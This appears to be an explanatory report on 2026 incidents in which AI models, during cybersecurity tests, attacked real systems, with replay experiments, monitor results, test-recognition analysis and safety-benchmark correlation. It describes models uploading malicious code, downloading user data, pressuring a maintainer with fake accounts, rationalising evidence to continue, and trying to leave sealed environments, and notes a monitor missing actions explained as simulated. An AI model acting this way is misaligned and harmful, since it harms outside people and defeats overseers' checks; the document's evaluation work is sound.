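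In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge with a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests.

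- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data and probably deleted at least one record.
- An unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into outsiders' accounts. It stopped when it realised that they were real.
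- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. It also broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were part of a simulation or exercise. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In its September assessment, Anthropic faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing their tasks even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It considers these faults unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

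Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays, though most of the time it only read data. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour seems to have depended more on permission than on whether the target was real. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

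An ability score would not have revealed any of this. A capture-the-flag test gives a point for retrieving the hidden text and nothing for stopping at the right moment, so a reckless model can score higher than a careful one.

Training can also change a model's propensities without changing its abilities much. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an earlier attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The technical steps were deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. Eight Claude models never attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

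Mythos 5 itself could have behaved better. Anthropic trained two versions, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version trained without the exercises because employees found it more usable and Anthropic's tests showed only a small difference in alignment. Anthropic now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would have blocked all three within the first 7,000 tokens. The instructions openly described a hacking exercise, which made the incidents easy to detect, but the classifiers also flagged more than 40% of the models' turns when given only the actions. These results are weaker evidence of how the classifiers would perform against an attacker who carefully disguises an attack.

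A monitor that reviews sessions afterwards did much worse on the Mythos 5 incident, flagging about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, the monitor flagged about 50%. A safeguard that works on one model may therefore fail on an equally capable model that explains its actions differently.

### AISI's replays

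During cyber testing by UK AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

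Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. Each replay began with a summary of the model's earlier work, plus up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

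The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the same situation. As they added evidence, it more often answered that the attack would harm a real person, but its attack rate stayed the same. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. These models could therefore have scored well on a questionnaire about right and wrong that covered the same situations in which they behaved badly.

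In the second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, from September, measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
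|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

The two columns count different things. Anthropic counts faking an identity, for example, which can happen well before any code is delivered. Its automated tester also tries to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as rates for real use. But in both tests Mythos 5 did far worse than Mythos 5.1, its more capable successor.

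### When a model recognises the test

The newer Claude models attacked less, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer Claude models gave that answer much more often.

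This weakens the evidence that the newer models are safer. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises the test, and otherwise attacks at a rate r. If it recognises the test in a share a of the runs, then:

observed attack rate = (1 − a) × r

If r is 60%, a model that never recognises the test attacks in 60% of runs, and one that recognises it 90% of the time attacks in 6%. The second model looks ten times safer, but both would attack equally often in real situations that neither mistook for a test.

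For recognition alone to bring a 60% rate down to Opus 5's 1%, the model would have to recognise the test in more than 98% of runs. It might recognise the test without mentioning it, since models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the decline to better alignment.

Anthropic's other evidence of improvement is mixed. When it replayed a decision point from the real Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. But in replays of the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never declined. In another experiment, adding exercises of the kind left out of Mythos 5's training reduced its tendency to reason its way around evidence, with the average score falling from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale where 1 is best. So training can probably improve behaviour,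 but it is unclear how much of the fall in AISI's attack rates came from training.

A model may also behave worse in a test than it would in reality because it believes its actions have no consequences. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overestimate how often it would do the same to real people. But it was still breaking the rules of its task, and Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real.

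In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. It advised caution, partly because models were getting better at noticing tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

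Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, and test recognition can make it look better behaved. Keeping the test private helps prevent contamination but is less effective against test recognition, because a model can still recognise an unfamiliar test from an implausible detail.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

A company might respond that it runs separate safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether these measure anything distinct from general ability. They used 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, to calculate one ability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by ability.

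Scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with models' general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two common tests of alignment with human preferences. Correlations with the computing power used in training were nearly the same. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher "alignment" score as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

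They compare these figures with the average correlation between two ability benchmarks, 67.5%. This is a little unfair, because a score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than a single test and tends to correlate more strongly with other measures. The combined score captures 70.8% of the variation in the ability tests, so a typical ability test should correlate with it at about 84% (the square root of 0.708). MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena is well below it. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which makes high correlations more likely.

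A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with ability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, an accurate test should show that. But the score then can't show whether a company did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and recommend that safety benchmarks report their correlation with ability.

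The 2026 attack tests measure something other than general ability. In AISI's results, OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable, while Anthropic's attacked less often after Mythos 5. But recognising a test depends partly on ability. If newer models get better safety scores because they are better at spotting tests, the scores will again rise with ability, and they will be misleading even when the scenarios don't test knowledge or reasoning.

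### Ability as an upper limit

There is still good reason to pay attention to ability records, because ability sets the upper limit on the harm a model can do. If a model can't work out how to break into a system, it won't do so, no matter how badly it behaves or how weak its safeguards are.

AISI's results support this. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason found in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, not concern about harm. GPT-5.5's 0% may therefore be due more to lack of skill than to restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues think differences in skill could partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and why the rate rose with each newer OpenAI model. If so, a model that does not attack in today's tests could have a more capable successor that does, even if both have the same attitude to the task.

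A model's abilities are also harder to remove than its protections. A safeguard can fail, someone can steal the model's files, and further training can change its behaviour. A record in a dangerous skill is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), significantly strengthened its protections because the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

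A benchmark record doesn't show how close a model will come to the upper limit, though. Anthropic tested how often its models tried to leave a sealed test environment without permission while doing ordinary technical work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the older and less capable models, tried in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. Testing only Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the three, would have missed this behaviour.
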